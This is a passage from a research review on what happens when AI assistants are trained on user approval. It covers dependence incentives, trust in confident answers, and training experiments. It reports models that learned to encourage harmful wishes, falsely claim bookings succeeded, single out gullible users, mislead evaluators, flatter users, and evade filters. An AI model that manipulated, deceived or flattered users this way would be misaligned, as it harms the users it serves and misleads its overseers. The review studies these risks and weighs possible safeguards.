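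The exact numbers depend on the chosen values, and the effect at the threshold is tiny. In a sixteen-round session, only one cultivating message is worth sending, and reliance reaches 1%. Without resets, the same advisor would send cultivating messages for 64 rounds in a row, until reliance reached about 47%. An evaluation that uses only short conversations could therefore miss the behavior, even though the advisor's reward is the same in both cases.

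Oberman compares safeguards by measuring how much value, judged by their original preferences, users can still guarantee themselves whatever the advisor recommends. In the simplest example, the user prefers a hard task to an easy one and would always choose the hard one if left alone. If the advisor recommends the easy one, the user can be sure of only 1 − ε of the original value per round.

Checking the user's reliance once, before release, gives no lasting protection, because later conversations change that reliance. Inspecting each message doesn't help either, because a message can build reliance while giving sound advice that matches exactly what the user would have done anyway.

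A limit on reliance that the advisor cannot alter protects the user. An employer could approximate one by requiring staff to decide a fixed share of cases without the advisor. In the simplest example, a cap of 10% means the user loses at most 10% of the value per round. The general guarantee is much weaker because small influences can add up over a long relationship. With γ at 0.95, it is informative only if the cap is below 5%. A cap also doesn't reverse damage already done. If each round carries a 10% chance of steering someone into a bad situation they cannot leave, about 90% of people are in it after 22 rounds. And if the cap leaves room to cultivate reliance, the advisor still has a reason to do so until reliance reaches the cap.

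A short enough session removes that reason, since the advisor has no time to make up for what it gave up to influence the user. But it doesn't limit influence within the session, which can be large if the user already trusts the advisor. Starting a new session also doesn't fully reset the user, who will still be in the habit of agreeing even if the company deletes the assistant's memory of the conversation. Short sessions would help more reliably if training also never counted approval from later sessions.

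The cap blocks good advice along with bad, and the reset gives up useful continuity. Oberman adds that neither safeguard prevents people from losing skills through disuse, the process that Huang and Vishnoi model. That process requires no incentive, so it would continue even if a developer removed every reward for dependence.

### AI systems that can change how people judge them

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues provides a general framework for drift, whether or not there is an incentive to cause it. It represents a person by a cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state, and the person may evaluate the same action differently in different states. Influence again means a change that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. There is an incentive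 for influence only if every policy that maximizes the AI's objective influences the person.

If the student in Huang and Vishnoi's model also becomes less critical as skill declines, the AI has influenced the student without any incentive to do so. The patient advisor in Oberman's model does have an incentive, because its best policy requires the user to change.

Carroll and colleagues prove when an incentive of this kind must appear. Their theorem covers a person with two possible states, where the AI can trigger a permanent move from one to the other. If the AI can achieve a higher average reward per step after the move than it ever could without it, and the horizon is long enough, the best policy always includes the move. This is because any one-time loss of reward becomes negligible when spread over enough steps. Permanence matters because the AI would lose more reward keeping the person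 in the new state if they could drift back.

Another case falls between drift with an incentive and drift without one. If flattery pleases users immediately and also builds reliance, even a myopic advisor will flatter in every round, and reliance will climb as in the table above. The remedy is to stop rewarding the flattery. Carroll and colleagues' definition counts this case as an incentive for influence, since the best policy changes the user. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* uses a narrower test, under which the advisor has no incentive to control the user because the change itself adds nothing to the reward the advisor is maximizing.

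A longer horizon can sometimes reduce unwanted influence. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, clickbait makes people distrust later recommendations, so a system with a longer horizon avoids it. Confident wrong answers could likewise make users distrust an assistant, if the users eventually discover the errors. Users who have lost the skill to discover them would keep trusting the assistant, so deskilling could remove one of the reasons for a long-horizon assistant to be honest.

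It is also hard to say which influence developers should prevent. A person's original wishes can be a poor guide. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there. If only his final judgment counts, the AI can instead meet that standard by changing him into someone who approves of whatever it did.

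Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence people would not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals requires the AI to do at least as well as inaction according to every version of the person, and in some of their examples only inaction meets that requirement. Dependence raises the same difficulty, because a change in skill or reliance is not automatically a harm. Someone who gives up mental arithmetic for a calculator, for example, may be happy with the exchange both before and afterward.

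### Lower expectations and a taste for confidence

Oberman leaves changes in the user's preferences to future work. Huang and Vishnoi use an outside evaluator, such as a teacher, whose standard is fixed. So neither model includes a user whose threshold for accepting an answer falls over time, or who increasingly prefers confident answers. Carroll and colleagues' framework could represent both changes as part of the user's cognitive state, but it doesn't specify whether or how an assistant would cause them. No model from 2025 or 2026 seems to represent either change directly, although some come close.

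The closest formal model of users lowering their expectations is a model of content platforms. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026), creators choose between high and low effort, and viewers either search for good items or watch whatever appears. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common. If the cost of searching exceeds its benefit, viewers stop being selective, creators stop making an effort, and quality collapses. With 20 creators, viewers who can watch half of the items, and a good item worth 1 more than a bad one, collapse is certain when the cost of searching is above 5. Even below that cost, a collapsed platform does not recover from a small improvement, because a few selective viewers are not enough to make high effort worthwhile for creators.

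The viewers in this model still value good items more, but they accept worse content because they have stopped looking for anything better. In a model of falling expectations, the threshold itself would have to move, perhaps toward the quality the user has recently received. An assistant could then lower the threshold only by giving worse answers for a while, which would reduce its approval. If its answers later improved, the threshold would rise again. The developer would gain mainly if worse answers were cheaper to produce. Rising quality would make users harder to satisfy, consistent with the harsher judgments that Chen and colleagues found among voters who compared chatbots.

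Three other models deal with declining scrutiny of the AI's answers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), workers who expect fewer errors spend less time checking. The model predicts that, beyond a certain level of accuracy, improving the AI does not reduce the rate at which workers who judge its accuracy correctly miss errors, because they check less as it improves. A simulation in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) adds social influence between users, which cuts the rate of checking from 0.29 to 0.004. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) assumes that the AI's own quality declines as fewer people can still correct its errors. In all three models, people may accept more faulty answers even though faults bother them no less than before.

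*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) comes closest to the confidence candidate. In its model, a user can either do a task herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay an AI agent that may fail. If she values success at 10 and avoiding the effort at 4, and the fee is 1, she should delegate only when the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent knows this chance and reports either high or low confidence. It receives the fee whether or not it succeeds.

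Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting cannot be a stable outcome in the two-round game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would treat a failure as bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation for honesty. When they had a language model play the agent and told it the true probabilities, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail.

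This explains why an assistant might sound too confident, but the user's tastes don't change. She cares only about results and revises her trust after each failure she sees. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes users who skip checking and judge answers by their confidence and fluency, but they are trusting and focused on speed from the start, so this is closer to a fixed bias than to drift. A preference for confident answers would grow with use only if those answers kept feeling rewarding even when wrong. That is most plausible where users seldom discover the errors, as with medical or legal questions they never follow up.

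## Experiments on whether people prefer confident answers to correct ones

The models of dependence do not show whether people favor confident answers. An experiment has to vary confidence and correctness separately to test whether presentation (*wp* in the acceptance rule) outweighs the faults a user notices (*sf*).

In an early experiment, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) gave five language models hidden instructions to change the tone of their answers, for example to sound cautious or authoritative. The models wrote how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions. One group of crowdworkers was told to look up facts and mark errors, and another scored overall quality. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

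| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found a factual error | The authors found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reversed the order, finding the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, which contained the most. In the acceptance rule, a confident tone can therefore lower *s*, the share of faults that a user notices, as well as add credit of its own.

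The experiment did not fully separate tone from correctness, because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also checked the sample themselves, knowing what the experiment was testing. Overlooking an error in a confident answer is also different from preferring that answer. Later experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like an answer, whether they believe it, and whether they act on it. For example, a patient may find a chatbot's reply pleasant to read and think it is probably right, but still phone the pharmacist before acting on it.

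### Liking an answer

In Hosking and colleagues' data, answers that seemed more assertive tended to get higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect). This may be partly because the cautious answers were less useful. When someone asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model instructed to be cautious replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. The instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

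Later evidence suggests that people mind unhelpfulness more than caution. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed a public dataset called PRISM, collected in late 2023. In it, 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, and then scored up to four answers to each of their own requests on a 100-point scale. Being "factual and informative" got an average importance of 89 out of 100, almost level with being helpful. The scores they gave showed a different pattern:

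| Feature of the answer | Change in score per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Phrases expressing caution or caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

The effect of cautious phrases was indistinguishable from zero, so hedging of this kind cost the models nothing. Refusing did.

People also perceived longer answers as more factual. The study measured factual content by the density of numbers and names, which had almost no relation to how factual people thought an answer was. This may be because density is a poor measure of factual content. People who gave a quality higher priority did not noticeably favor answers that scored higher on the text-based measure of it, but they did favor models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. The gap between what people say they value and what they reward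 therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it. The analysis did not check whether the answers were correct, so it cannot show that anyone gave up accuracy for length, and longer answers may simply contain more useful facts.

Two years later, 530 of the PRISM participants returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They talked with four models side by side without knowing which was which. A separate language model graded how far each one took clear positions instead of hedging. This trait had no detectable effect on people's ratings once the analysis accounted for length, flattery, friendliness and specific detail. It had a small positive effect (an odds ratio of 1.07) in another analysis, which looked at which model people ranked first. Taking a clear position on a controversial subject isn't the same as sounding sure of a fact, but these results give little support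 to the idea that people strongly dislike hedging itself.

### Believing an answer

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of confidence with correctness, in *When Should I Trust This?*. They showed each of 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot giving a correct or incorrect answer to one question, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The incorrect answers said to water a snake plant every day, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high. About 4,100 participants also saw a signal that the chatbot had high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a change of wording.

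On a 5-point scale of perceived accuracy, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Correct and incorrect answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively, so correctness and confidence had equally large effects. Warren and colleagues found no sign that one effect depended on the other. Adding the two effects gives an estimated rating of about 3.7 for both confident wrong answers and hedged correct ones. In the acceptance rule, *wp* and *sf* were roughly equal.

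This tie arose because people barely noticed the mistakes, not because they strongly preferred confidence. The signal moved ratings by only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the gap in trust between correct and incorrect answers grew from 0.08 standard deviations to 1.94, and the differences between types of signal disappeared. People who had seen a high-confidence signal also lost more trust on average (0.57 points, against 0.41 for low confidence). People who know which answer is correct clearly prefer it, and they may penalize misplaced confidence.

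Smaller studies also show that expressed certainty can influence people more than correctness does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people made decisions with an AI's advice and rated their confidence in those decisions. The AI's stated certainty had a larger effect (a partial eta squared of 0.12) than the correctness of its advice (0.03), but high certainty raised people's confidence by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a 7-point scale.

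Length can have a similar effect to a confident tone. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people estimated the probability that a language model's answer was right. For 179 of them, the explanations varied in both certainty of wording ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and length. For GPT-3.5, one of the models used, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one 34, and a bare statement of certainty 9. People believed an answer more when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer.

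Longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at telling the answers apart. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations failed to convey.

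### Acting on an answer

An answer's wording affects whether people rely on it much more than how much they like it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's".

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave a similar task to bilingual people, 45 for each language paired with English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The researchers separately measured how often models were wrong when they used strongly confident phrases. They multiplied this error rate by the rate at which participants relied on such phrases to estimate how often people would rely on a confident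 error.

| Language | Reliance on strongly confident phrases | GPT-4o wrong when strongly confident | Estimated reliance on confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

Models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same people were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, which canceled out much of the benefit of the extra hedging.

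The last column is calculated from error rates on a different set of questions. Nobody in the experiment saw a complete answer, right or wrong, so nobody chose a confident error over a correct answer. Relying on a confident phrase can also be sensible. If GPT-4o is right 89% of the time when it sounds certain, someone who doesn't know the capital of Kiribati has good reason to believe its confident answer. Tone was also informative in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), where hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. But it is a weak cue, because three quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge.

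Testing whether people use such cues well requires showing them both right and wrong actions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) did this with 210 people in Britain. Participants played someone telling an AI which puzzle piece to place. They read recorded exchanges, judged each move, and said whether they would accept it, undo it, or ask for more information. The researchers varied what the AI said about its move, or let participants see its board.

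| What participants got | How confident the AI sounded (0–100) | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generic message | 86 | 79% | 78% |
| A description of the chosen piece | 86 | 79% | 57% |
| A description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 59 | 74% | 36% |
| Hedges placed according to the AI's own uncertainty | 57 | 60% | 50% |
| A generic message and a view of the board | 83 | 65% | 30% |

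With a generic message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. Well-placed hedges halved acceptance of wrong moves and lowered acceptance of correct ones by only 5 points. But the researchers placed those hedges using the right answers, which a real assistant doesn't have. Hedges placed according to the AI's own uncertainty lowered acceptance of correct moves by 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7, compared with the description alone, because on these puzzles the AI's uncertainty did not distinguish its correct moves from its wrong ones.

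When people could see the board, they could spot the AI's mistakes and accepted far fewer of them, even though it sounded almost as sure as before. This is the strongest evidence against a simple preference for confidence. A plain description of the piece also helped, without making the AI sound less sure. Confidence seems to guide people mainly when they have little else to go on, and even then it doesn't always persuade them. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected an AI's confident accusations.

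According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that first-person hedges in search answers made users' own answers more accurate, but also made users less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it. A developer who looked only at approval might therefore remove a feature that was helping users. However, Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

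Knowing that an answer is doubtful also does little for people who have no better answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people judged more accurately which answers were right but did not choose better answers themselves on multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. In the acceptance rule, their unaided alternative *u* was too low for better judgment of *q* to help.

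### Does using an assistant strengthen the preference?

These results could reflect a fixed bias toward confident answers. None of the experiments gives people the same choice between confidence and correctness before and after a period of using an assistant, so they can't show whether use makes confidence more attractive.

*PRISM-X* comes closest to testing whether people's preferences change as they use AI more, because it followed up with the same people after two years. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, and three quarters of participants used them more often than before. Kirk and colleagues showed each person the description of a good AI that they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalized guidance.

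This is some evidence against a large change in what people say they want. It is much weaker evidence about what they reward, since stated priorities poorly predict which features raise people's scores. Showing people their own words may also encourage them to agree. The study had no comparison group whose use had stayed low by chance, and it did not test a confident wrong answer against a hedged correct one.

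Chen and colleagues compared frequent and infrequent users within the original dataset and found no detectable difference in how well people's stated priorities matched their ratings. That comparison is more about self-knowledge than a preference for confident answers, and people who choose to use assistants often may differ from others in many ways.

The effect of using AI assistants may depend on how often people discover confident errors. The loss of trust in Warren and colleagues' experiment suggests that such discoveries could teach people to discount confidence.

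A suitable experiment would run for several months and randomly assign people to one of three groups. The first group would use an assistant that always sounds certain. The second would use the same assistant, with the same errors, except that it would hedge where it is likely to be wrong. The third would use an ordinary search engine. Half of the people in each assistant group would regularly learn which of the assistant's answers had been wrong.

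At the start, at the end and again after a month's break, everyone would choose between pairs of answers of equal length. The answers would come from an unfamiliar assistant, so that people could not just apply what they had learned about the one they had been using. Each test would need new questions of matched difficulty. Three kinds of pair would help to separate a growing taste for confidence from a loss of scrutiny:

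| Pair of answers | What more frequent choice of the first answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Confident and correct, or hedged and correct | Confidence counts for more (*w* has risen) |
| Confident and wrong, or confident and correct | People notice fewer faults (*s* has fallen) |
| Confident and wrong, or hedged and correct | Either change, or both |

For each pair, people would say which answer they liked better, how likely each was to be correct, and which they would use if a correct choice earned them money. If the share using the confident wrong answer rose from 50% to 60% in the group with the always-certain assistant, and from 50% to 53% in the search group, the assistant would have raised that share by seven points more than search did.

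Such a study would need about 220 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, if each person judged 20 pairs of a given kind in each test and individual changes had a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Keeping people in their assigned groups for months would be harder than recruiting them, since only 2% of the people in *PRISM-X* had still never used a language model by 2025.

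Results from the group with the hedging assistant would need careful interpretation. If its hedges were accurate, people would have good reason to learn that its unhedged answers are more likely to be right, and they might choose confident answers more often as a result. That would be reasonable with this assistant but could mislead them with another. People couldn't learn this from the always-certain assistant, because its tone is the same whether it is right or wrong. If its users still came to favor confident answers, but those regularly told about its errors did not, that would be strong evidence that the preference grows when mistakes go undiscovered.

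## Training experiments in which user approval is the reward

The experiments on confident answers fixed the assistant's behavior and measured how people responded. The recommender prediction also requires that the reward shape the assistant's behavior, which researchers test by training a model for user approval and looking at what it learns to do. If the model gets better at exploiting weaknesses people already have, that supports only part of the prediction, because the people must change as well.

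### Simulated users who can be exploited

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In each round the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the training algorithm made highly rated answers more likely. The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

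| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error, which the user could not see | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice to someone undecided about a harmful act | A good mood after the user had tried it | To leave out the drawbacks |
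| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all of these conversations. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, and Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Assuming that every user rewards bad advice is unrealistic, so in the therapy setting the researchers made only some users exploitable and gave those users background notes that hinted at gullibility or overdependence on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to advise everyone else properly. It could still identify the exploitable users when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

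Training finds such a small group because treating it differently raises the average reward. Suppose 2% of users are exploitable, and that sound advice earns 1 point from an ordinary user and 0 from an exploitable one, while harmful encouragement earns the reverse. Giving everyone sound advice then averages 0.98 points, and giving everyone harmful encouragement averages 0.02. A model that gives each group the response it rewards averages 1.00. That is only 0.02 points more than sound advice for everyone, but the reward includes no penalty to offset the gain.

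Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harm. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely helped, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another language model discard harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. A version of this filter that used a list of written principles was not clearly better. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to raise doubts about the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

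Standard tests also missed the problem. Scores for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them against the evidence, often hardly changed. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores did not change at all. Adding safety examples improved the scores, but the harmful behavior continued.

The undecided users come closest to the full loop, in which the model changes a user who then gives more approval. Once the model had talked them into the harmful act, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. But the researchers had written that response into the simulation, and they call the setup unrealistic. Like the recommender simulations, the experiment shows that training can find a change in users that raises approval if one exists, but it can't show that real people change in this way.

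The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. Training over up to ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than the short version, so the experiment hardly tests the patient advisor in Oberman's model. Other studies used real people, either to judge a finished model or to supply the ratings.

### Real people as judges

In Wen and colleagues' experiment with real evaluators, approval rose while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' own errors rose too:

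| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, preference model from public votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, preference model built for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

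In the middle row, the evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They were no less careful with the trained model's work. They used their full three minutes on the passages in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But its faulty programs often passed all of those tests, and they were more tangled and harder to read. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

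The training behind these figures had a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the passages drastically. In about 87% of cases, what remained did not contain enough information to answer the question. The preference model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for how correct it sounded. When they repeated the original training, the model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

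They then reran the version based on public votes, using a newer model that could read whole passages and reason step by step. The preference model could also see the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the preference model's scores rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two versions. About a third of the programming problems had also lost part of their text.

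A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that the cuts are common in training software and that hiding the passage fairly imitates raters who have no time to read a long text.

People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, so the human results still stand as measurements, but they support a narrower claim than the paper's title. If neither the model nor the source of its reward can tell which answer is right, training can improve only how convincing the answer sounds. That may be common in work that raters can't check, but training on approval doesn't necessarily produce it.

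Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one shopping assistant on ratings that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the customer had learned how the purchase turned out. Then 200 real people, each with a requirement such as an 8K television, shopped with one of the two assistants.

| Ratings used in training | Real people's rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Regretted their decision |
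|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| In hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The model trained on immediate ratings made false claims about the products, such as saying that a television had a feature it lacked. These claims hardly improved its immediate ratings. The difference was 0.05 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people per model. Once people knew the outcome, they rated the model much lower. One session with a misleading assistant had not lowered their standards, but neither this study nor the one by Wen and colleagues followed anyone long enough to see whether months of such sessions would.

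### A live test with heart reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta went further than either study by training on real users' ratings and testing the result on real users. They trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted heart reactions. The weights for helpfulness and safety were the same in all three. They then randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million messages per version.

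| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 100 | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a preference model trained on annotators' judgments. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's rise is wide, from about 1% to 19%.

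The farewells arose because users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message with "bye" was twice as likely to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who hadn't finished. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A system trying to keep people talking would say goodbye less and ask more questions, so this looks like the result of a myopic reward. Han and colleagues note that such behavior may please users now but reduce later engagement.

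This experiment provides no evidence that the users changed. Comparable people gave more hearts to a warmer assistant, which they might have done on their first day. Meta could have tested for such a change by moving everyone back to the baseline version after a few months. If people who had used the aggressive version then gave the baseline more hearts than other users did, that would mean they had become easier to please, while fewer hearts would mean they had become used to the warmth. Hearts are so rare that detecting a 5% difference would take more than six million messages per group, which is feasible for a company of Meta's size but not for most researchers.

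### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on approval makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees with it in a share *a* of its answers. If agreement earns *d* points more reward than a correction, and β measures how hard the training pushes toward high-reward answers, a simplified form of their result gives the new share *a*′:

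$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{a}{1-a}\,e^{\beta d}$$

This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another. If a model starts out agreeing with the false belief 20% of the time (*a*) and agreement earns one point more than correction (*d* = 1), training with a β of 1 raises agreement to 40%, and a β of 2 raises it to 65%. If corrections earn one point more instead, a β of 2 cuts agreement to 3%. The starting rate also matters, since with *d* = 1 and a β of 2, a model that starts at 1% reaches only 7%.

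The direction therefore depends on the sign of *d*. To estimate it, Shapira and colleagues had publicly available preference models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested something false. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Stronger training thus increases sycophancy on a large minority of questions, even though the preference models scored corrections higher on most.

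They also suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the mistaken belief. If they are right, thumbs ratings from users would produce more sycophancy than judgments from separate annotators.

Developers train successive versions of an assistant, so a small shift in behavior might accumulate. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or mystical cheerfulness, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step has no further effect. When the new version only imitated the old one's text, the trait usually faded or stayed level. In one set of 270 runs, it clearly grew in only 12.

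Under preference training, by contrast, the optimistic and mystical traits often grew over several rounds, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers stayed mostly coherent. In each round, the researchers trained the latest version of the model to favor its own answers over the original model's. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared, and the one exception stopped growing after the second round. A developer can therefore limit the buildup by restarting from an earlier model instead of continually updating the same one.

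No people took part, and the preference for newer answers was a fixed rule. A trait can therefore keep growing while the taste that rewards it stays the same, so increasingly flattering assistants would not prove that users had come to want more flattery. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a likely candidate for such growth, but they did not include it in the preference rounds. Imitation can also be harmful. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that models repeatedly trained on their own output could become more willing to answer harmful requests, even when simulated users praised their refusals.

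Approval can also rise because people choose the assistant that suits them. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained copies of the same model on simulated feedback from audiences that were 90% Democratic or 90% Republican. The copies then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree. In a smaller test, drawing the feedback from the whole population cut the difference from 32% to 4%. An earlier experiment with real people found that political identity predicts which assistant they choose, but the researchers only simulated the full cycle of choosing, rating and retraining. If this cycle happens in practice, each company's model will please its users more easily, even though none of them have lowered their standards.

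### How far present training rewards approval

Approval still has a place in the training of most assistants. Roe and colleagues say that almost all developers include a stage of preference training, and that companies often update released models using fresh reactions from users. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that exploiting the biases of preference models was a known issue in leading models and contributed to sycophancy. But developers now combine approval with other rewards, and these differ in what happens to a mistake that a user would miss:

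| Source of the reward | When does a hidden mistake lose reward? | What the model can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks the result | When the check covers it | Gaps in the check |
| A model that applies written principles | When that model notices it | The judging model's own biases |
| A paid annotator | When the annotator notices it | Weaknesses that annotators share |
| The user's own rating | When the user notices it | That user's particular weaknesses |

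If a check catches every mistake, a convincing mistake has no advantage over an obvious one, because the reward no longer depends on a person noticing it. An incomplete check can still reward mistakes. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from running the program on only two easy tests, and the trained model produced faulty programs that passed simple tests. A check can also reward guessing if it gives no credit for admitting doubt.

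Developers can write principles that instruct the judging model to prefer a correction to flattery, which addresses the bias that Shapira and colleagues measured. They recommend such methods to avoid inheriting annotators' biases. However, the protection depends on the quality of the judging model, which may itself have learned from human approval. The principles used as filters in the experiment by Williams and colleagues failed, but this is weaker evidence against written principles than it seems, because the filters only screened a reward that still came from exploitable users. A developer who replaces that reward altogether removes more of the incentive to win users' approval.

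Williams and colleagues point out a reason that users are easier for a model to exploit than annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's messages and any stored memory of earlier conversations contain clues about that user.

These safeguards are strongest where answers are easiest to check, as in mathematics and programming. No program can verify a reply to someone whose marriage is failing, and Meta's training gained the most hearts in conversations of that kind. But training in one area can carry over to another. Liang and colleagues trained only on shopping conversations, yet the model trained on hindsight ratings also made fewer things up on general tests, averaging 0.50 against 0.44 before training. The model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.43. Honesty learned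 on checkable tasks might likewise carry over to personal advice, but their experiment did not test that.

Hindsight ratings are a promising remedy for hidden mistakes, because people judge the assistant after seeing the result. They offer less protection against drift, since Alice, whose assistant soothed her until she was content to eat badly, would also rate it highly in hindsight.

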